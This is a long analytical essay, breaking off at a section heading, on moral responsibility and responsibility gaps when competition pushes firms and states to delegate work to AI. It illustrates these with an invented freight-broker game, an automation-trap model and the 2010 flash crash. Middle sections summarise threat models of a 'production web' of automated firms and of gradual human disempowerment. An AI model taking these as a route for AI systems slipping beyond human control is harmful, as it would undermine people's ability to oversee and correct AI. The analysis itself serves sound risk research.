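# The problem of many hands and responsibility gaps in competitive AI adoption

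## What does it mean to answer for an outcome that nobody chose?

Some harms, such as climate change or a traffic jam, result from the separate choices of many parties, none of whom chose the outcome. Two ideas help explain why responsibility for these harms is hard to place. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems fitting although nobody can properly be blamed. Both ideas bear on competitive delegation, in which firms or states hand decisions or work to AI because their rivals do so, or because they expect them to.

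In an invented case, ten freight brokers compete in one region. Each finds hauliers to carry its customers' goods, agrees a price with both sides and keeps the difference. For years their staff did this by telephone, and most hauliers had contracts that ran for a season. Then one broker, whose customers complain about waiting until morning for a quote, lets an AI system price urgent loads overnight and wins business. Another loses two large customers to it and does the same. A third adopts AI because it cannot hire enough night staff, and a fourth because its lenders ask why its costs are higher than its rivals'. Within a couple of years, nine of the ten use AI to set prices, choose which hauliers to sign and decide when to let them go. The last broker loses customers every month until it adopts AI too.

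None of the ten directors lied, broke the law or made any agreement with a competitor. But their pricing systems now reprice against one another all day, which makes it risky to fix a price for a season, so contracts last only days. Small hauliers cannot borrow against work that could end so soon, and many close. The brokers are no better off. All ten have the systems, so none has an advantage over the others, the systems cost money, and the employees who knew the hauliers have left. If one broker went back to the telephone while the others kept their systems, it would lose its customers. All ten directors would prefer the old trade. The owner of a three-lorry firm that has closed wants to know who is responsible.

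### Senses of responsibility

She may only be asking what caused the closure. Anything that brings an event about is causally responsible for it, even if it isn't a person. Caruso and Pereboom's *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* gives the example of a fallen branch that damages a roof. A person who causes something is not necessarily morally responsible for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for it.

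Hormio explains in *Collective responsibility for climate change* that moral and legal responsibility both measure a party's conduct against a standard. The standards differ, so a party can be responsible in one sense but not the other. Civil liability is a legal duty to pay for damage or comply with another court order, and Caruso and Pereboom note that it can arise without intent to harm, as when a faulty product or a pet injures somebody. A broker whose system cancelled a contract without the agreed notice may well owe the haulier money, even though the director was asleep at the time. The same broker may owe nothing in law for declining to renew thirty contracts in a week, however shabby that was.

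Another sense of "responsibility" causes particular confusion in a trade that runs partly on software. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used "role responsibility" for the duties that go with a position, and Caruso and Pereboom accept that an AI system can have this kind of responsibility because it has tasks to carry out. "The system is responsible for prices" is then true, but it doesn't help the haulier. People can also take responsibility for something, in the sense of taking charge of it, without having been at fault. A broker could do this by setting up a fund for failed hauliers, without admitting any fault.

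Blame and answerability are different parts of moral responsibility. Blame exposes a person to resentment, indignation and perhaps punishment. Someone who is answerable can be asked why he decided as he did and whether he thought it right, and can then face a demand for an apology or reform. Caruso and Pereboom think that nobody ever deserves blame in the most basic sense, because nobody has the kind of free will it would require. They still accept answerability, because they think the questioning can be justified by its aims, which include reconciliation and the wrongdoer's moral improvement. The distinction is useful even to someone who doesn't share their scepticism, because the haulier can question a director before anyone has settled whether he is to blame.

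Philosophers disagree about what "answerability" means. David Shoemaker ties it to a person's judgements about reasons, while others use it for something closer to moral responsibility in general. In the broad sense that suits the brokers, a party is answerable when others may justifiably demand that it explain its conduct and put things right, whether or not it is to blame. But each director can only give reasons for buying his firm's system, since nobody had reasons for what happened to the trade.

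Responsibility also has a direction in time. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to do something. Once the moment for meeting the obligation has passed, the party is responsible in the backward-looking sense, and praise or blame comes into question. Not every backward-looking duty rests on blame, however. Hormio takes from the philosopher Henry Shue the example of cleaning up one's own mess, a duty that rests on having made the mess, with or without fault. Some forward-looking duties rest on nothing in the past, only on being able to help. So the question of who should compensate the haulier and the question of who should see to it that contracts run for a season again may have different answers, and the second answer may be a government that had no part in the story. (Caruso and Pereboom also use the words "backward-looking"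 and "forward-looking" for two ways of justifying blame, by what the wrongdoer deserves or by the good that blaming him may do. That is a separate dispute.)

### When blame fits, and what defeats it

Philosophers disagree about the details of blameworthiness, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks find wide agreement on three conditions. First, the party must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A broker's director meets this condition, but on the usual view the pricing system does not. Second, the party must have had causal control, meaning that it performed the act or caused the result. Each broker controlled its own contracts but had little control over the length of contracts across the trade. Third, the party must have known, or been in a position where it should have known, that it was doing wrong or that its conduct had unacceptable consequences. The broker that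 moved first could hardly have foreseen the closures, but the one that held out had watched them for months.

There may therefore be no single firm that fully meets both of the last two conditions, although every firm meets each of them to some degree. The broker that started the process knew least about where it would lead. By the time the best-informed broker joined, most of the damage had been done, and its staying out would apparently have changed little.

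Blaming someone for the result of an act takes more than blaming them for the act. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio proposes, in a principle reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, that someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that the knowledge conditions hold. She has a parallel principle for blame. Under that principle, a broker may not be to blame for the state of the trade, because buying the system may not have been blameworthy, one firm's purchase may not have caused that state, or the firm may not have been able to foresee it. Andrew Khoury argues that people can be to blame only for what they will, never for what their willing leads to. If he is right, the haulier has no one to blame for the outcome, and neither does the victim of an ordinary crime. We could judge the directors only by how much harm each was prepared to risk,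 though the haulier's claim to compensation would be unaffected.

Even where the three conditions seem to hold, something may defeat the blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish three such defeaters:

- A justification is another obligation that outweighs the one the party failed to meet, so that it did nothing wrong. Their example is a man who breaks a promise to help a friend move because his mother needs urgent care. A broker might say that it dropped a haulier in order to pay its own staff that month.
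- An excuse is something about the situation, such as coercion or innocent ignorance. A broker might plead that nobody could have known what ten pricing systems would do to one another.
- An exemption applies to a party that lacks moral control altogether, as a small child does. The pricing system belongs here, if it counts as an agent at all.

Others may still demand decent conduct from an excused party, but not from an exempt one, a distinction that goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". The haulier can therefore still make demands of a broker with a perfect excuse. The line between justification and excuse also matters, because "we would have gone under" can be either. The broker may mean that keeping the firm alive was worth the harm, which is a claim to have acted rightly, or that the pressure was too great to resist, which is not.

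A defeater does not always clear a party of blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of a drunk man who had no control over what he did but is indirectly to blame because he could have prevented it while sober. A director who cannot say why his system dropped a particular haulier may be in the same position, because he could have insisted on notice periods or a human check when he signed for the system.

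### Ten firms, and the ten together

A brokerage is a group agent, an organised body that can form aims and act on them through a decision procedure. Peter French, who did much to shape this idea, looked for decision-making rules and a chart of who does what. Christian List and Philip Pettit require that a group agent have a view of how things are, a view of how they should be, and the capacity to act when the two differ. A brokerage meets all these conditions. Its accounts record a falling market share, its board sets a target, and its staff and software act. It would also remain the same firm if everyone in it were replaced.

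Such a body can decide things that no member favours. Suppose a board of three will hand over the contracts only if the system is accurate, staff can override it, and hauliers will accept it. Each director doubts a different one of these points, so each would refuse if deciding alone. But they vote point by point, every point passes by two to one, and the firm goes ahead. The decision is still the firm's, because everyone accepts the vote as how the firm decides. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks appeal to such decisions when they describe the agency of organised groups as irreducibly collective.

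Some philosophers deny that a group can be to blame. H. D. Lewis called the idea "barbarous" in 1948, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, and R. S. Downie objected that collectives have no moral faults because they make no moral choices. Defenders reply that a firm with a board and settled procedures does make choices, on purpose and for reasons. If the critics are right, only the people inside a broker can be to blame, not the broker itself, and the haulier's ten suspects become several hundred.

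The ten brokers together are an unorganised group, with no board, no shared funds and no way of making decisions together. French called such a group an aggregate, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the usual conclusion that any responsibility of an aggregate falls on its members individually. The same article sets out Joel Feinberg's four ways in which a group can be liable, none of which fits the freight trade well. First, a group may be liable for the wrongs of a few members, but this applies to groups with strong solidarity, such as clans and tribes, and rivals lack that solidarity. Second, members may share a fault that does harm only in some cases, as when many people drive drunk and one has an accident, but here every broker contributed to the harm. Third, a group may be liable through the contributory fault of each member, which presupposes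 that each was at fault. Fourth, the fault may belong to the group and to none of its members, which is plausible for a body with a will of its own but hard to make sense of for ten competitors.

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that an unorganised group can be responsible for failing to organise. In her example, three strangers find an injured man under a collapsed building, cannot agree on what to do, and do nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia finds her verdict puzzling, since the blame seems to divide fully among the three. Held also required that the necessary action and its good result be obvious to a reasonable person. The freight market, unlike the man's bleeding leg, did not meet this condition in its first year, though it may have later. The brokers do at least know one another, which the strangers did not, so they may be what Larry May calls a putative group, an aggregate with enough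 potential leadership and solidarity to organise itself. It is doubtful that ten rivals have the solidarity, and competition law generally forbids them to fix prices together, but it does not generally forbid them to ask a government for a rule on contract lengths. Elizabeth Cripps defends a roughly similar duty for climate change, asking individuals to press governments to act and to build collective action where there is none.

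### How responsibility can go missing

The haulier's question may have no answer for two reasons. The first, Thompson's problem, is that so many people contributed, across ten firms and their departments, that each person's part looks too small or too innocent for blame. The second is that people understand too little about the machine. Matthias had in mind systems that learn, and so act in ways their makers and users could not predict, which undermines the conditions of both control and knowledge. A director in the freight trade can plead both reasons, saying that nine others did the same and that he does not know why his own system stopped offering contracts for a season.

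Neither plea proves that any blame is missing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are accidents, for which no blame is fitting and so none is missing. For other harms, *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) assigns indirect blame to designers, manufacturers, regulators and others behind the machine. Their definition of a gap is also too narrow for the freight case. It requires that an artificial agent, meaning a machine or an organised group, did something for which blame is fitting although no human being can be blamed. The ten brokers together are not an agent, so at the level of the whole trade no one "did something". To ask about a gap there, one has to start from the harm and ask whether blame for it seems fitting at all.

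When nobody chose an outcome, people may or may not have lacked control over it. Van de Poel and Sand's *Responsibility beyond Control* describes a paradox in which new technology gives people more control over their surroundings but also creates risks that they can hardly control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks speak of a control gap when an agent has less control over what it does than it morally ought to have, and any of the brokers might have one. But even if all ten closed theirs, so that every director understood his system, set limits on it and could switch it off, contracts might still run for days, because a broker that promised a price for a season would still lose money to the nine that did not. Nobody chooses the price of bread either, and few people regard that as a loss of human control, so the complaint must be about more than the lack of an author.

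## How can competition spread AI to a point that no firm wants?

Suppose a broker in this story gains 5, in business won and wages saved, by handing prices and contracts to AI. Each broker that does this also costs every broker in the trade 1, including itself, because contracts get shorter, hauliers close and the remaining hauliers charge more. If no broker delegates, they all stay at 0.

A director who delegates gains 5 and bears 1 of the harm, so she ends up 4 better off than if she had not. This holds however many of her nine rivals delegate, because the harm they do to her firm doesn't depend on her choice. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. But if all ten directors delegate, each firm gains 5 and bears 10 of the harm, for a net loss of 5.

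| Brokers using AI | Each broker that uses it | Each broker that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 9 | −4 | −9 |
| 10 | −5 | – |

The first broker to delegate makes money. Once five have delegated, the early movers are back where they started, and from the sixth onwards every broker is worse off than before anyone bought a system. The tenth broker still gains by delegating, moving from −9 to −5, but it leaves each of the other nine worse off by 1.

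Promises would not help, because a director who believed all nine rivals' promises to keep their telephones would still gain 4 by breaking her own. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a fee of more than 4 for each broker that delegates.

The table covers only brokers. Their customers can now get a quote at midnight and may be better off, while the hauliers have lost a lot. Ordinary price competition also leaves sellers poorer than if they could agree to stop competing, but few people think that is a reason to permit cartels. So an outcome that no firm wants may still be good, and anyone who calls the brokers' outcome bad has to consider its effects on everyone else involved.

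### When a broker would rather wait

Suppose instead that delegating gains a broker only 0.5 if no rival has done it, because customers with nowhere faster to go will wait until morning. If any rival has done it, the gain is still 5, because delegating keeps customers who would otherwise leave. The cost to each of the ten is still 1.

A broker that delegates alone now ends at −0.5, so it waits as long as the others do. Once a single rival has delegated, delegating is again worth 4 more than waiting. "Nobody delegates" and "everybody delegates" are therefore both stable, meaning that no broker gains by being the only one to switch, and all ten prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A promise not to delegate can help here, because a broker that trusts the others to keep it has no reason to break it.

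With these numbers, however, a director does better to wait only if she thinks the chance that at least one rival will move is below one in nine. If her nine rivals decide independently, she must be almost 99% sure that each one will wait. One broker with its own reason to move, such as the firm that could not hire night staff, is enough to make the rest of the trade follow.

Once every broker has delegated, the two versions look the same. Each broker is at −5 and would fall to −9 by going back to the telephone alone. An observer therefore can't tell from the trade today which game the brokers were in. The observer would need to know what each broker would have done at the start if certain that nobody else would delegate.

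This difference matters for blame. In the first version, a director who says she delegated because her rivals did is giving a reason that did not affect her choice, since delegating gained her 4 whatever they did. It makes more sense to ask who had the power to change the payoffs, and whether she ever asked them to, than to reproach her for not trusting her rivals. In the second version, her rivals' choices did give her a reason to delegate, but we can still ask whether she tried to find out what they intended and whether she told them she would wait if they did. The broker that moved first in the first version did what any of the others would soon have done. In the second, it ended a situation that could have lasted, perhaps because it feared that another broker was about to move. Whether either kind of pressure excuses anyone is a separate question.

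### A model of firms that automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a formal model that in effect includes the first version as a special case. In their model, workers who lose their jobs to AI lose wages and spend less, and because the firms share customers, each firm's layoffs reduce every firm's sales.

The model has N identical firms, each choosing what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI, which the authors write as s. It also destroys some spending on the firms' product, written ℓ. This is the wage, multiplied by the share of their income that workers spend on the product and by the share of lost income that nothing replaces. Because sales divide equally, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a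 rate k. A firm that has automated a share α of its tasks therefore gains s − ℓ/N − kα from the next one, and it carries on until the gain is zero:

- acting separately, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k;
- acting together for the highest total profit, they would automate (s − ℓ)/k;
- the gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

A firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so automating to this point is a dominant strategy. Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, other income replaces 30% of what they lose, and k equals the wage. Ten firms will then each automate 66.5% of their tasks, which leaves workers worse off and earns the firms less profit than if they all automated 35%. The gap between these two shares widens as the number of firms grows. A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss of demand itself.

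Without the rising difficulty, and with s at 5 and ℓ at 10, the model gives the brokers' table. The incentive to delegate depends on the number of competitors. If the same total harm of 10 fell on only two brokers, each would bear 5 of it for a gain of 5 and would have no reason to start delegating. Adding a third broker would reduce each one's share to about 3.3, which is low enough that all three would delegate.

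Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this is not a failure of communication, and they test several ways out. Private deals fail because firms cannot see one another's automation, cannot easily undo it once they have paid for it, and always gain by cheating. In the broker example, if six brokers could bind one another not to automate, each would end at −4 instead of −5, but the four outside the deal would end at 1, so every member would rather be outside. A universal basic income or a tax on profits does not change a firm's decision about whether to automate the next task. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm it does to other firms, closes the gap completely. For the brokers, that tax would be 9.

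More capable AI makes matters worse in the model. When AI raises output as well as cutting costs, each firm expects to take customers from the others, but the gains cancel out when they all do the same. Lower prices also let people buy more, a benefit the authors acknowledge the model leaves out.

The model covers one industry in one period with identical firms, and its result depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they move into better-paid jobs, spending rises, and the same reasoning implies that firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because past waves of displacement caused lasting losses of earnings. They also say that too few workers have been displaced so far for the predicted fall in profits to be visible, and they claim to have found a structural weakness in markets, not a crisis under way. The jobs data also need careful interpretation.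 The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that employment of young workers in some occupations exposed to AI began to fall when AI models could still do little, and that higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may explain part of the fall.

Firms could still delegate more to AI. The share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census Bureau question that did not change, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (the economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). Among companies with revenue above a billion dollars, *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at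 37%. We would expect adoption to spread without raising profits given the brokers' numbers, but we would also see this if companies were still learning to use the tools, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

### Structural risk and the production web

Writers on AI risk had been describing such traps for some years before the layoff model appeared. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of sorting the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system badly, and accidents, where a system fails, because both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed a structural perspective, which means studying how a technology changes the situation in which people compete and how that situation changes their use of the technology. They argued that the level of risk would often be much the same if any one party behaved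 differently. With an avalanche, it is more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off. The brokers fit this description, since if one of them had abstained, the other nine would have ended at −4 instead of −5.

They give examples of AI creating pressure on states and of competitive pressure shaping how firms use AI. AI might make nuclear missiles and submarines easier to track, so that a state in a crisis would feel pressure to strike before it lost its own, even if every AI system worked perfectly. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian although it had detected her in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. This case fits the structural account less neatly than they suggest, because someone still decided to switch off the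 braking, even though competitive pressure explains why.

Within a country, legislatures and courts can change such pressures for everybody at once, but no authority can do this between states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. He was describing the second version of the game, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

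Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable, based on whether a unified group made the technology, expected it to have a large effect, foresaw harm, and intended the harm. Their first type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from systems for which no one in particular is primarily responsible.

To show how far this could go, they tell a story about a "production web". Competing companies sell software that helps managers run their firms, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that automate negotiate and deliver faster. Those that keep people fall behind on price, and in the end nearly every company has either automated or closed. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and a few other industries come to supply everything they need from one another, so they can run without people as workers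 or customers. Life improves for a time. Then the firms start to use up land, water and air that people need, and by then nobody can stop them without great disruption.

Critch and Russell break the story into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is still useful to those who adopt it.
2. Competition pushes institutions to hand over control, both to work faster and to deal with other institutions that work fast.
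3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow down.
4. The closed loop of firms has no commercial reason to protect people.

The brokers' numbers account for the first two steps. They account for the third only if nobody can change the payoffs, and the story simply assumes that regulators fall short. The authors recommend regulation with foresight, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, so they evidently think the third step can be avoided.

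### The flash crash

Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a real case of diffused responsibility, in which trading programs from many companies interacted to wipe more than a trillion dollars off US shares in minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Much of the trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange that runs the E-mini market, counted more than 250 firms and 9,000 user accounts active there within the hour.

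On 30 September 2010, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which concluded that a single large order had triggered the crash. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect the value of shares it held. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's summary of the findings, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The more the other programs traded, the more this one sold. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm it sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45, the standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, according to the official account as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a study of high-frequency trading.

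At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter and change orders, and that this led to the rally. The company had a reason to praise its own safeguard, but the rebound also begins at the pause in slides from the SEC (2010).

Individual shares took longer to recover. By CME Group's account, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several of them, but orders moved to other venues, and Accenture's shares traded at one cent while the E-mini was already climbing. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel all trades more than 60% away from the market price. The five-second pause had stopped everyone trading the E-mini on CME, but the New York slowdown applied to only one of several venues, so traders could go elsewhere, much as customers would leave a broker who went back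 to the telephone.

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, with spoofing, which is misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year and in 2020 was sentenced to a year's home detention. People still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash. He was to blame for deceiving other traders, but neither he nor the firm that set its program to ignore the price chose a trillion-dollar fall. The fall also depended on hundreds of other traders whose programs stopped buying.

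### Gradual disempowerment, and whether it assumes its own conclusion

The flash crash was over within the hour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that might take decades and might be impossible to pause. Its hypothesis is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any machine takeover. The paper argues that these systems serve people tolerably well at present for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human work. If AI does the work, the second reason no longer holds, and the first weakens as people earn less and so have less to spend.

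Firms that keep strict human oversight eventually lose to firms that hand authority to AI. Kulveit and colleagues add some reasons not covered by the brokers' numbers. A trained AI system can be copied for the price of the computing, while a skilled clerk takes years to train. Firms must pay minimum wages and social contributions when they employ people, but so far they face few such costs when they use AI. And once people expect a job to go to AI, they stop learning it and firms stop teaching it. A broker whose experienced staff have retired may be unable to return to telephone trading, whatever its rivals do.

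Competition can begin to spread AI this way without machines replacing people outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first compete with teams of people and AI, which might win on efficiency while the values expressed in their work drift away from those of people working alone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that profit from replacing workers will use the money to influence governments and public opinion, which could make it harder for people who notice the spread of AI to stop it. In the broker example, the firms can try to influence whoever sets the fee for delegating.

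Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts are insufficient because they presuppose a fairly smooth spread of AI that meets little opposition. In them, feedback only makes things worse and the public stays passive. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck for rules on AI in 2023. Rules on AI also differ between the United States, the European Union and China, so a single worldwide slide is unlikely. He expects AI's spread to follow paths that branch and sometimes reverse, and thinks that fear of advanced AI may disrupt society before the AI itself arrives.

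Part of this objection fails, because the spread of AI among the brokers follows from the payoffs and doesn't have to be assumed. But the payoffs are themselves assumptions, and Jedlička has a point here, since resistance can change them. If hauliers refused to work for any broker that dropped people without notice, the gain of 5 would shrink, and below 1 delegating would no longer be worthwhile. Anyone who assumes the gain stays at 5 for thirty years needs to explain why nobody managed to reduce it. The influence of rich firms over governments is one such explanation, though Kulveit and colleagues argue for it more than they demonstrate it.

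Resistance also has to reach every competitor, because a strike at one broker sends its customers to the other nine. A strike or law that covers the whole trade changes the payoffs for all ten. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His historical cases are, as he says, analogies, and they do not show how often resistance succeeds. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) closes by suggesting that where such an economy ends up is a design choice. That may be so, but in the first version of the game no single firm can make that choice, because it requires the power to bind all the firms.

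### What developers and governments said in 2026

The companies that build AI also compete with one another, and several of them spoke openly about it in 2026. In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, February 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

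In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competes with Anthropic, posted "Dario is right".

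Anthropic's February change seems to fit the second version, since it makes what the company will do depend on where its rivals are. Altman's promise to match looks like the assurance that version calls for. But statements in favor of slowing down together fit the first version just as well, because there too every firm prefers 0 to −5 and has good reason to recommend restraint to the others. The two versions differ in whether a developer that was sure of its rivals' restraint would keep to its own, and no public statement can settle that. Outside evaluators would help in either case. In the second version, their reports might be all the assurance the companies needed, while in the first, somebody would also have to punish any violations they found.

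Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). If he is right, neither version applies, because a company would suffer enough of the consequences of releasing an unsafe model to make it wait. One delay is weak evidence for that, because it shows only that Meta could hold back one model for a while, not that it could do so as a rule while others go ahead.

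Governments have shown little wish to change the payoffs. Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). After he met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Beijing confirmed the dialogue under a plainer name. The channel may help each side learn what has gone wrong on the other, which is useful in the second version, but it does not oblige either to slow down. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so if a company gains by breaking it regardless of what the others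 do, signing does not remove that gain.

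## What is the problem of many hands, and does it reach beyond a single organisation?

The problem of many hands began as a problem about government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in different ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Philosophers at the time were debating the problem of "dirty hands", which asks whether politicians must sometimes do things in office that would be wrong in private life. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) complained that these philosophers imagined a leader who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone, although few real decisions are made that way.

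The same difficulty arises inside a single freight broker. Suppose its system declines to renew thirty hauliers' contracts in a week, although nobody decided to drop thirty hauliers. The director bought the system. The operations manager set the profit margin below which it drops a haulier. A clerk who knew the hauliers warned the manager that the margin was too high. An engineer at the software company had left on a setting that let the system act without anyone's approval.

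An investigator could find all this out and still not know how to divide the responsibility, which is why Thompson thinks the difficulty exists "even in principle". In practice, according to Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, people who bear some responsibility are also less likely to notice it when many hands are involved, and others are less likely to hold them to it.

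### Blaming the top, or blaming everyone

Thompson thinks the two usual answers distort the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical answer blames whoever is at the top, here the director, who may have known less about the margin than anyone. This answer can also suit leaders. Thompson notes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else responsible. The director could apologise to the hauliers without anyone ever asking the operations manager about the margin.

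The collective answer blames the organisation as a whole, or everybody in it equally. Thompson (2017) objects in *Designing Responsibility* that if we hold only the organisation responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. The clerk who gave the warning is then treated the same as the manager who ignored it. We ordinarily make finer moral distinctions, and *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, Dobel's (1988) review of Thompson's book on political ethics, lists several that Thompson defends. People who fight a policy are less responsible than those who push it, and people with more knowledge, access or resources are more responsible than those with less.

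Blaming only the organisation still burdens individuals, because its members bear the effects of any penalty and particular officials have to carry out any reform. Thompson doesn't object to fining organisations, as long as individuals are also held responsible.

### Cause and will

Thompson prefers personal responsibility, which has two criteria. The causal criterion is that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome. The volitional criterion is that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

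Thompson's causal criterion is the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Dobel quotes him calling this test "deliberately weak". Many people meet it, including all four who had a part in dropping the hauliers, if the week would have gone differently without any one of them. Thompson borrows from Joel Feinberg the distinction between listing the many conditions that produced an event and singling one out as "the cause". We usually single out the act that departed from what we expect of someone in that position. An oil executive may have contributed less to a blowout than the workers on the rig, but we may still name him as one of its most important causes if he neglected his duty.

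Under the causal criterion a person is either responsible or not, while the volitional criterion also allows degrees. The clerk did what he could with what he knew. The manager knew about the warning and could have lowered the margin, so he is more responsible than the director, who could also have lowered it but never heard the warning. If the director had arranged not to hear such warnings, Thompson would not accept his ignorance as an excuse. The director also need not have foreseen this particular week to be responsible, if he should have known that a system set to cut costs would probably drop people too fast.

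Because these criteria apply to people rather than posts, responsibility follows a person from one job to the next. Thompson's example, as Dobel recounts it, is Abe Beame, who was mayor of New York during the city's fiscal crisis. Beame was hardly to blame for the steps he had to take as mayor to control the crisis. But he had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, and Thompson assigns him a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis.

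Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. We may find nobody who caused the environmental harm from an oil spill, but several people who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. He concludes that we can identify responsible individuals far more often than the hierarchical and collective answers suggest.

### When the shares fall short of the harm

By 2017 Thompson had identified a limit to this method. Even after investigators give everyone who made a mistake a fair share of the blame, the harm may be greater than all the shares together. His examples include the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and led to a spill of nearly five million barrels of oil. Managers had approved riskier pipes than the company's own standards allowed, supervisors had ignored early warnings about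 equipment, and the rig's operator had skipped a certification. Each mistake was serious, but none was on the scale of the spill.

It isn't obvious what adding up responsibility means. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* describes two assassins who independently shoot a mayor, either bullet being enough to kill her. It treats each assassin as fully responsible for her death, so finding the second does not halve the guilt of the first. If responsibility is not a fixed total divided among people, their shares cannot fall short of that total. Thompson's point survives this objection if he means that the wrongs people did are small compared with the resulting harm.

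In the first version of the brokers' game, each broker that delegates does 10 of harm across the trade. When all ten have delegated, the harm to the brokers is 100 and each has caused a tenth of it, so all of the harm has a cause. But if ignorance excuses the broker that moved first, nobody is to blame for its 10. A shortfall in blame can therefore arise because some contributors have a good excuse, as well as because small mistakes combine into a large disaster.

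*Tax Justice Beyond National Borders* calls the missing part a "responsibility shortfall" and suggests that one way to prevent it is to accept a collective responsibility that goes beyond the members' own responsibilities. A firm could perhaps take on the missing part in this way. Thompson instead focuses on design responsibility, meaning responsibility for the structure that produces the outcomes.

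### From one office to many companies

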